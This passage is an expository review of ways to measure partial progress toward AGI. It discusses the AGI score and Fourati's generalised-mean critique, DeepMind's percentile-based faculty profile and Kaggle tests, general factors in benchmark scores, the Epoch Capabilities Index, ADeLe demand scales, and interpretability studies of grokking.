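| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing, spotting errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new kinds of problem | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
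| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

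An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and a third of that gain came from vision and hearing. The GPT-4 in the table couldn't take in images or sound, so it got none of the 20 points available for those two faculties. A person who is blind and deaf would lose most of those points too, and nobody would conclude that this person is a fifth less intelligent. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors, and some of the visual tasks, such as mentally rotating a shape, do that. But a system can't show that it can reason about pictures if it has no way to receive them.

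The scores are also coarse. Every entry in the published tables is a whole number of points, so a system gets either the single point for adaptation or nothing. GPT-4 gets zero for reasoning, which the paper describes as "negligible" ability. That's a reasonable summary for judging whether GPT-4 matches a well-educated adult, but someone looking for one per cent of general intelligence needs to know whether "negligible" means none or a little. The AGI score therefore has its own floor effect, repeated across dozens of narrow abilities.

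The paper specifies tasks and gives examples, but it doesn't provide an automatic test. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available, so two careful graders could reach different totals for the same model.

In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Some of GPT-5's scores are probably a poor guide to newer models. For instance, GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, but GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests much the same skill. GPT-5's zero for memory storage may have remained accurate for later models. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", without the ability to keep learning from experience (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026).

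### How a 57% becomes a 24%

Adding up the points treats the ten abilities as interchangeable, which lets a system make up for having no memory by being better at maths. Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, so a good measure should penalise imbalance.

He uses the generalised mean, a formula that includes the ordinary average as a special case. If a system has n scores, s₁ to sₙ, each from 0 to 100, the generalised mean is:

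Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. Suppose a system scores 80 on one ability and 20 on another:

| p | Name | Result for 80 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 40 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 32 |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 20 |

The formula is undefined at p = 0, so mathematicians use the value it approaches there, the nth root of the product of the n scores. A system that scored 50 on both abilities would get 50 in every row. Fourati calculates the mean for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results into a single number, which he calls a measure of coherence.

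| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

So on the same test results, GPT-5 is either more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way there. Changing the weights has a much smaller effect. Doubling the weight of reasoning and the three kinds of memory would lower GPT-5's ordinary average in the current table only from 57% to 51%.

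The zero for memory storage causes most of the trouble. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the whole result zero, however good the other nine scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. Unfortunately, the result depends heavily on which tiny number he picks. Here is GPT-5's geometric mean in the current table with three different replacements for its zero, on the scale from 0 to 100:

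| Replacement for zero | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 24% |
| 1 | 39% |

All three replacements describe a system with practically no long-term memory, and no memory test is precise enough to justify choosing one of the first two over the other. Yet the largest makes GPT-5 look two and a half times as close to AGI as the smallest. Fourati states a replacement of 0.000001, which would give about 10%. His published figure of 16% matches a replacement of 0.0001, probably because he applied the 0.000001 to scores that run from 0 to 1, as he does in his appendix.

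Averaging over different values of p reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With the current table, Fourati's measure gives GPT-5 about 23% if the zero becomes 0.0001 and about 36% if it becomes 1.

Fourati also imagines a "GPT-6?" that is identical to GPT-5 except that its memory storage improves from 0 to 30 out of 100. In the current table, that would raise the ordinary average from 57% to 60%, but his measure from about 23% to about 54%. A team that slightly improved one missing ability could then report that it had more than doubled its progress towards AGI. This might be fair if poor memory had been limiting the other abilities, but the measure would rise just as much for the same improvement in any other ability that started at zero.

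As evidence for his measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard set of language puzzles. This is weak support because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them. Later models solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2, but no one has shown that they have nearly all of the ten faculties.

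The same choice comes up within each ability. GPT-5 earned its 6 points for auditory processing by recognising speech and speaking well, while scoring zero on rhythm, musical judgement and hearing the separate sounds in words. If Fourati combines these scores with a geometric mean, auditory processing falls from 60 out of 100 to nearly zero. Reasoning falls from 70 to 19, or to 5 if all the parts count equally. He concludes that even 24% is an upper limit. But one could equally conclude that the geometric mean is too harsh, since a person with no sense of rhythm can hear well in most situations.

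Whether to penalise imbalance depends on how much each ability relies on the others. A strict mean, such as the harmonic mean, makes sense if, as Goertzel and Wigmore suggest, a missing component severely impairs the rest. The breadth of language models' abilities is evidence against this. The harmonic mean also gives GPT-5 a score of 0%, which doesn't distinguish it from a system with no abilities at all.

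Hendrycks and his co-authors concede much of this. They say that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and that a single total could be misleading. They give the example of a system that scores 90% because it is perfect in nine abilities but scores zero for memory storage, which would give it a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total, which seems right, especially for weak systems, where most scores are close to zero and the total depends more on the formula than on anything the tester measured.

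### When one ability covers for another

A profile is only useful if each score reflects the ability it names. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn about "capability contortions", in which developers use a system's strengths to compensate for its weaknesses, creating a "brittle illusion of general capability".

Their main example concerns memory. A language model can consider a certain amount of text at once, known as its context window, and developers can fill this with an entire software project or all of the user's earlier conversations. The model then seems to remember last week because it is rereading the transcript, which it will have to do again tomorrow. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that this takes a lot of computation and fails for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a model that often makes up facts can look them up with a search engine. This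 hides its inability to reliably recall what it already knows, and doesn't give it a memory of its own experiences.

People also use diaries and search engines, so it isn't obvious that a system should lose points for doing so. Burnell and colleagues are more permissive in their *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* framework. They want to test what a system can do, regardless of how, and they recommend testing the whole system along with any built-in tools. A model with a good automatic notebook could then get a respectable score for memory. They admit that this is awkward, because it is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They also note that a history quiz stops being a test of memory if the system can search the internet.

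Longer tests that ask for more than facts would help, since a notebook is good enough for remembering a grocery list. For example, a tester could spend a month teaching a system to negotiate through a hundred practice conversations, then give it an unfamiliar opponent. A person would have got better in ways they couldn't write down. If the system with the notebook improves as much as a person does, there is little reason to call its memory fake, but if it can only quote its notes, the objection was correct.

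The distinction matters for predicting progress as well as describing it. A developer who can compensate for a weakness with a longer context window has less reason to fix it, and overall results may keep improving until the workaround reaches its limit.

### Google DeepMind's profile without a total

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their framework in March 2026. Eight of its ten faculties are basic, such as attention and memory. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine several of the basic ones. The list has no separate entry for mathematics. It also leaves out speed, which they would measure separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

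They propose three steps:

- Give the system many tasks for each faculty. Keep the tasks secret, vary their format and difficulty, and have an independent party check them.
- Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools.
- For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the system beats.

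Comparing systems with a sample of people is the biggest improvement on the AGI score. In *A Definition of AGI*, 100% represents mastery of everything on the list, which very few people must have. GPT-5's 57% is therefore hard to interpret, because an ordinary adult might score 90% or 70%. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier proposals lack robust comparisons with human performance. A percentile at least has a clear meaning, since a system at the 50th percentile for reasoning does better than half of the people who took the same tests.

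They don't add up the ten percentiles. A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half of the sample in each faculty. They suggest further scrutiny even for a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

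Percentiles have a serious disadvantage, though, which is that they can't distinguish between systems that score below every human in the sample. Suppose 1,000 adults take a memory test and the worst of them remembers four words out of twenty. A system that remembers three words and a system that remembers none would both beat 0% of the sample. In most of the ten faculties, percentiles presumably wouldn't distinguish a mouse from a stone. Testers could avoid this by also publishing the raw scores, or by using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task together with the ability of each examinee. Burnell and colleagues mention this method as an option for combining results within a faculty. It could show how far a system falls below the weakest human, as long as the test included some tasks easy enough for the system to pass.

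The paper illustrates the approach with profiles of three hypothetical systems. It doesn't score any real ones, because good tests don't yet exist for several of the faculties.

### What has come of the tests so far

To get more tests, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, on 17 March 2026. It covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had a month to design tests and try them on leading models, competing for a share of $200,000.

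In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon says that he and a partner won a prize for executive functions with Turn Bench, a set of simple games. In one game, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Halfway through, the goal changes, and the player may need to change plans.

Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five in-game days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and then that it had to finish what it had started. In another game, based on Pokémon battles, a model called Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn. It then wasted about ten turns confirming that the alternatives were worse, and by then the game had reversed which creatures were strong against which.

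A single exam score would not have separated these problems. Haiku identified its mistake but still didn't change course, which looks like a lack of flexibility, whereas Qwen failed to use something it had already found. But the comparison with people was based on only five, all of whom found the battle games quite trivial. They are far from a representative sample of adults, and their results can't produce a useful percentile.

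zxsimon is frank about a deeper limitation. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking tests of human ability to success at work, he writes, but little of the kind exists for language models. He had no way to show that a model that does well at the farm game will plan well in a real job. He also worried that a different prompt might have made the models try harder, in which case the score would partly measure the prompt.

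In November 2026, DeepMind launched another public test, Humanity's First Exam, which uses 544 prompts to measure reliability (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). The test checks whether a model gets simple, everyday questions right every time instead of just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A three-week competition offers $50,000 for tasks that the best models still get wrong.

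Reliability isn't one of the ten faculties, but a profile can be misleading without it. A model that answers a simple question correctly 90% of the time would get a good average score. If a job required ten such answers in a row, the model would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A person who knows the answer will usually give it ten times out of ten. For a very weak system, one correct answer in twenty could reflect either a small ability or a lucky guess, and only repeated trials can distinguish them.

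### The "emerging" level

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at DeepMind, had already proposed a simpler way to describe partial progress. It rates a system on performance and generality separately, so a narrow chess program and a broad chatbot go in different columns. In the general column, the lowest level above "No AI" is "emerging", for a system equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human across a wide range of mental tasks. The next level, "competent", requires the performance of a median skilled adult. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and similar chatbots of the time at the emerging level.

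This has an advantage over both the AGI score and the newer profile, because it explicitly recognises that a system can be general without being very good at anything. But the "emerging" category is very wide, and its minimum standard is fairly high. A system with the broad abilities of a small mammal would have no level of its own, since it can't match even an unskilled person.

The label also hides the unevenness that a profile shows. GPT-4 in 2023 knew far more about science than an unskilled person but couldn't remember a conversation from the day before. Someone who hears that it was an "emerging AGI" learns that it was broad and not yet competent, but not what it lacked. The 2026 framework provides that detail but no longer offers a convenient name for the result, which may be a worthwhile trade-off.

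### Tests designed for people

All of these measures except the levels use tests that psychologists developed for humans, or tests modelled on them. Legg and Hutter warned that a computer could pass such tests with special-purpose methods. For example, repeating a list of digits backwards strains a person's memory and attention, but a few lines of code can reverse a million digits.

In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe showed that this problem extends to whole IQ tests. They wrote a small program that obtained ordinary human scores on several of them, mainly by applying specialised methods to common types of question, such as continuing a number sequence. The program had nothing like ordinary human intelligence and couldn't, for example, have understood an explanation of what an IQ test was for.

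Defenders of human tests can reply that the program succeeded because the tests were narrow and predictable. The AGI score covers far more abilities, including recalling films, holding a spoken conversation and following a user's preferences over time, and Sanghi and Dowe's program would score zero on most of them. Hendrycks and his co-authors also specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and suggest rewording the questions or replacing them with similar ones to catch systems that have merely learned the test. Burnell and colleagues would keep the questions secret. A program with a method for each familiar type of question should do much worse under these conditions.

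This reply works well for a small program but is less convincing for a large bundle of programs. *A Definition of AGI* gives 4 points for speech recognition, 3 for producing images and short videos, 3 for verbatim memory, 2 for arithmetic and 1 for quick calculation. Ordinary software can do something close to each of these. If someone connected a speech recogniser, an image generator, a calculator and a hard disk to the right questions, the bundle might score around 13%, almost half of GPT-4's total, without having any general intelligence.

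Machines may also have abilities that no human test covers. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may be irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems will probably develop others that don't fit the list. Language models, for instance, take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point, and say that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects a system's work in the real world. Without that evidence, it is unclear whether a low score for attention predicts serious failures in a machine, as it would in a person.

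The bundle of programs would have more trouble with tasks that need several abilities at once. *A Definition of AGI* already includes some, such as answering questions about a film, which takes hearing, sight and working memory. A speech recogniser can write down the dialogue and an image program can describe each scene, but neither can explain why a character who heard a noise in the first scene refuses to open the door in the last. To answer that, someone would have to connect the programs so that they could use one another's results, even for films that nobody had chosen in advance. The bundle would then be starting to become the sort of interacting system that Goertzel and Wigmore were trying to build.

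## The view that a common factor in test scores reveals general ability

Hendrycks and his co-authors chose to give all ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* the same weight. Psychologists can instead calculate weights from test scores, by looking at which tests the same people tend to do well on. Some researchers think this method can also reveal general ability in machines, even in those that have little of it.

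### How test scores produce a general factor

People with good verbal skills also tend to have better memories, work faster and find it easier to rotate shapes in their heads. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on many mental tests correlate positively with one another, a pattern known as the positive manifold. He proposed that a single general ability, g, explains these correlations.

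A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they have a perfect positive one. Ilić and Gignac (2023) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that the average correlation between mental tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50.

The simplest way to extract a general score is principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from one person to another. Suppose that there are four tests and every pair correlates at 0.6. After rescaling, each test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4. No test is special, so the weights must be equal, and by convention their squares add up to 1, which makes each weight ½. The variance of the weighted sum is then:

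¼ × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.6) = 2.8

The 4 is for the four tests, and the 12 is for the six pairs, counted in both orders. The result, 2.8, is called the eigenvalue of the first component. It is 70% of the total variance of 4. If the tests were uncorrelated, the first component would still account for 25%, because each test contributes a quarter of the total.

Factor analysis is a similar method that counts only the variance the tests share. On the same four tests, a single factor explains 60% of the variance instead of 70%. So two studies can report different percentages for the same pattern of scores if they use different methods.

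AGI usually means a level of ability, but Gilles Gignac and a colleague have proposed that it should mean the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among scores on different tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that people at every level of ability have general intelligence, and that researchers have found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer. On this view, a weak system can have a low general score, just as a weak student can. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, also favours batteries of tests, because they show small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss. He accepts that a battery is no use for a system that fails every task in it.

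### General factors in language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, such as summarising news articles, solving maths problems and predicting the next piece of a text. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but the researchers found three factors rather than one general factor. They interpreted these as comprehension (33% of the variance), predicting text (31%) and reasoning (17%). Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse.

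The paper warns that 29 models is a small sample, that its statistical model fitted the data poorly, and that naming a factor is partly subjective. A second method gave much the same three factors, which is reassuring.

The reasoning scores also show a problem with using factors to study weak systems. On a scale where the average is zero, the two best models scored 3.58 and 3.11, while 23 of the 29 fell between −0.60 and −0.01. Most of the reasoning tasks were probably too hard to separate these 23 models, and a factor calculated from test scores can't recover differences that are missing from those scores.

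Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and 591 remained after they removed near-copies. Scores on all 12 tests were positively correlated with each other, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor explained about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

This doesn't mean the models had more general intelligence than people. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and the three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. None of the tests covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac therefore call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill the models acquired in training.

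If the tests are similar enough, a very large first component is almost guaranteed. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports one that explains 95% of the variation in ten models' results on 23 tasks, but all the tasks are about cybersecurity.

Other studies use broader sets of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses ten popular benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) concentrates on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of maths. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) includes four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work. *Messier* (2026) covers agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools.

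| Study | Systems | Tests | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% for three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for a general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for a single factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% for the first component |
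| *Messier* | 55 | 5 groups | 55% for the first component |

Zhu's 96 systems include some models more than once, with different settings. *Messier* also analyses individual benchmarks instead of groups, and there the first component explains only 25% to 34% of the variance. Some of that drop occurs because the researchers replaced missing results with an average rank, which tends to weaken the correlations.

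Researchers can also disagree about the number of factors in the same data, because they can choose among several rules for when to stop extracting them. Zhu used a rule that kept one factor. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used looser rules and found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

Krakauer removed the general component to look for specialisation underneath it. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then correlated negatively, and the average correlation was −0.24. He concluded that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But removing the component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average from its five scores. The remainders must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25, whether or not models trade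 one skill for another. The pairs that stayed positive, such as advanced maths with science, are better evidence of specialisation than the negative average.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, also gives each model one general score. But the index is built on the assumption that one number is enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and say that this assumption is false. They made it because it was simple and they wanted to see how well it would work.

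Their problem was that developers rarely test old and new models on the same benchmarks. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted this formula to all of them at once:

Score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

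Here is what the formula gives for three imaginary models on two imaginary benchmarks, with α set to 4:

| Capability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 50% |

The hard benchmark barely separates the two weaker models and the easy one barely separates the two stronger ones, but together they rank all three. This is how the index avoids floor effects. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2, which would both score zero on a very hard maths benchmark even though GPT-2 is substantially more capable.

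The index can therefore place a weak model, as long as someone has tested it on easy enough benchmarks. It doesn't measure what fraction of general intelligence the model has, because its zero is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, the common-sense benchmark that Roitblat criticised. On their scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so GPT-4's score is 60% of GPT-5's. If they had set zero one unit higher, the scores would be 0.60 and 1.65, and the percentage would fall to 36%, although the gap between the models would still be 1.05.

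The index, like any single score, also can't distinguish a narrow model from a broad one that is mediocre at everything. Ho and colleagues exclude models with three or fewer results, which at least stops a model trained for one test, such as Cognizant's, from ranking high on that test alone.

Ho and colleagues looked for further dimensions by checking where the formula's predictions went wrong. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Greg Burnham, also at Epoch AI, nicknamed a second dimension "Claudiness" in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) similarly reports that, in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, two numbers per model were enough to predict the missing scores about as well as possible.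 One number reflects overall capability, and the other shows which subjects a model is relatively strong in.

### A general factor without general ability

Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern in test scores from the claim that a single capacity causes it. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson described how the pattern could arise without one if the mind has many small skills, each test draws on a sample of them, and any two samples overlap.

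Imagine that there are 100 skills. Each person has a fifty-fifty chance of having each one, and having one skill doesn't make any other more likely. A test uses 60 skills chosen at random, and the score is how many of those 60 a person has. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, since each skill in the first test has a 60% chance of being in the second. The correlation between the two scores is the shared part divided by the whole:

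36 / 60 = 0.6

Four tests like this would give a first component with about 70% of the variance, the same as in the earlier example, even though these imaginary people have no general ability. Someone with a high score has more of the 100 skills, and would do no better than anyone else on a new test that used none of them. A person with real general ability could get the same scores on the original four tests, but would probably do better than others on the new one.

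Thomson's model fits language models fairly well, because developers train them on text about nearly everything and many small skills could each help on several benchmarks. But his model only shows that a general factor doesn't require a general mechanism, so language models could still have one.

Language models' scores also correlate for more obvious reasons. If psychologists gave the same tests to children aged 4 to 16, the older children would do better at almost everything, and a very large general factor would appear. Release date has a similar effect among models, because newer ones tend to do better on most benchmarks. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with release date and have nothing else in common, they'll correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

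Researchers have tried to remove this effect. When Krakauer took out the trend over time, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Zhu did the same with different models, and the share of common variance explained by the first factor fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop is very uncertain, though, and could easily be zero.

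A model's size is another shared cause of its test scores. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, a model's general score correlated at 0.54 with its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. According to Zhu, removing the estimated effect of size in that study lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

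So release date and size explain some of the pattern, but apparently not all of it. A drop is also hard to interpret, because later models really are better than earlier ones, just as a 16-year-old really is more capable than a 4-year-old. As Zhu notes, controlling for release date removes genuine progress along with anything spurious.

None of these adjustments removes the effect of shared training data. Krakauer points out that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and then try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Models from a company that prepares thoroughly will do well on all of these benchmarks, so part of the general factor may measure preparation rather than general ability.

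A more basic problem is that a factor describes differences among the systems in a sample, so finding one doesn't show that any particular system is general. Imagine 100 companies that each sell a box of ten unconnected programs, one for chess, one for translation and so on. Rich companies can afford better versions of all ten. Scores on the ten tasks would correlate strongly across the boxes, and a general factor would appear, but it would measure the companies' budgets. Now imagine 100 copies of one general system. Their scores would differ only by chance, so no general factor would appear.

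For the same reason, the size of the factor is a poor measure of progress. Krakauer suggests that if models were approaching AGI, a single component should come to account for more of their performance. In his data, the first component's share instead fell from 92% for models from the year up to March 2024 to 77% for models from the following six months, while the average score rose from 59% to 80%. The fall may not mean much, because each group had only seven models. But even if it is real, the later models did better on average across the same five tests, so it would be strange to treat the fall as a loss of general ability.

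### Using the factor to make predictions

Someone choosing a model for a job may not care what causes the factor. If the factor predicts how well a model will do on untested kinds of task, it is useful, and a system with a slightly higher score has made progress in a practical sense.

The evidence for this is fairly good. Zhu left out each of the four professional benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A model's average score explained about 77% of the variation. Release date and model size explained only 46%, so the average reflects more than newer and larger models being better. Using three factors instead of the average explained slightly more, 81%.

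The first of the three factors explained only 11% of the variance, probably because extracting three factors spreads general ability across all of them. So a simple average can be a better measure of general ability than the factor a statistics program labels "factor 1".

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with models' time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete by how long people take to do them. The scores explained 85% of the variation in time horizons among models left out of the fitting, although the formula for capability does not include time. Individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%.

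These successes are weaker evidence of general ability than they look. When Zhu predicted one professional benchmark, the predictors included the other three, so they already covered tasks of a similar kind. Capability scores and time horizons have both risen with each generation of models, and almost any two things that rise together will predict each other to some extent. The predictions also apply only to systems like those in the sample. Language models are built and trained in similar ways, so one that is good at law questions is usually good at medical questions too. There's no reason to expect this of a chess program or an Animal-AI agent.

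A different approach predicts a system's performance from what each question demands instead of from how other systems did. In 2025 Lexin Zhou and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, introduced ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), a set of 18 scales for abilities such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects. Following written instructions, GPT-4o rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, where 0 means a question demands none of the ability and 5 means it demands a great deal. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

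The researchers tested 15 language models and used the ratings to predict which questions each would get right. The predictions were better than those of programs that worked from the text of the questions, especially for tasks and benchmarks left out of the fitting.

This approach is more promising for recognising partial general intelligence than a common factor, because a system's score doesn't depend on which other systems are in the sample. It can also explain why a system failed. If a weak model fails a question that needs a little reasoning and a lot of chemistry, a tester can try questions that need the same level of reasoning but no chemistry. An ordinary total would record the same lost mark whether the model lacked the reasoning or the chemistry.

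The scales still need enough easy questions, which most existing benchmarks lack. They also rely on a language model's judgement of what a question demands, and a question rated easy may be hard for a machine. But the scales should make a box of unconnected programs easier to spot. It would pass some questions with a reasoning demand of 4, in the subjects its makers had prepared for, and fail others with a demand of 1, so no single level of ability would describe it.

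## The view that one must look inside the system

A common factor and ADeLe's scales both rely on a system's answers alone. Some researchers think that testing only the answers can miss a small general mechanism inside a system that mostly memorises. In the earlier example, ten-digit sums revealed the crude carrying routine only because it sometimes got one right. If the routine had been half-finished and never produced a correct answer, the program would have looked like a table of stored sums.

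The alternative is to examine the system's internals. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what calculations a neural network's weights perform. They use the term "circuit" for a group of parts that together do one job.

### A network that adds around a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest case of a hidden general mechanism. The researchers trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

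The network soon got every training question right but did badly on questions outside the training data. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other questions rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Anyone who had tested the network after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised the training questions.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It represents numbers as rotations around a circle, and gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score of roughly:

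Score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The sum runs over five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers call the key frequencies. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5, because every cosine equals 1. If the sum used only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For an answer that is wrong by 8, for example, the cosine for k = 14 is 0.998. But the cosine for k = 35 is −0.990, and the total for all five is only about 1.4.

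When the researchers removed the key frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, it did slightly better than before. So the network was using this method to add.

They could then look for the method earlier in training, using two progress measures. Both rely on the network's loss, which is higher when its answers are worse.

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output. It falls once the general circuit starts to form, because the researchers have stripped out the memorised answers that would otherwise get in the way.
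- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training questions after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers depend on many frequencies, so losing five hardly affects them. If this loss rises, the network has started to use the general circuit even on questions it had memorised.

| Passes through the training data | Loss on new questions | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
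| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls | The network memorises |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises | The general circuit forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | The memorised answers disappear |

The general circuit grew for about 8,000 passes while performance on the ordinary test did not improve. Performance jumped when the network lost its memorised answers, which had presumably been outweighing the circuit's output on new questions. Training included weight decay, a constant pressure to keep the weights small, and the general circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Without this or some similar pressure, the networks' test performance never jumped.

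*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes an explanation of grokking as a competition between the two circuits. This explanation correctly predicted that a network could "ungrok", losing its ability to generalise.

### Progress without partial credit

On some problems, a test score cannot show partial progress. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), a network might receive a string of 50 ones and zeros and have to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even, without being told which three. There are 19,600 possible sets of three positions. A network that has found two of the right positions but uses a wrong third will be correct exactly half the time, which is no better than chance.

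In almost all of the designs that Barak and colleagues tried, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then suddenly dropped. The networks do not seem to have been trying combinations at random until they found the right one. If they had been, some would have found it early, but none did in a million runs on a small version of the problem. Networks that started with the same weights also took about the same time to learn, even when they trained on different examples.

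The researchers found that training steadily strengthened the weights for the positions that mattered. For a simplified network, they proved that the error is at least 49% for nearly all of the training time.

One of their progress measures is the largest change in any weight since training began. Its growth is recognisably different when there is a rule to learn than when the labels are random. Unlike restricted loss, it doesn't require knowing the solution in advance. But an observer can't tell from it whether the network is learning something general, which is what matters here.

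### A general mechanism for copying

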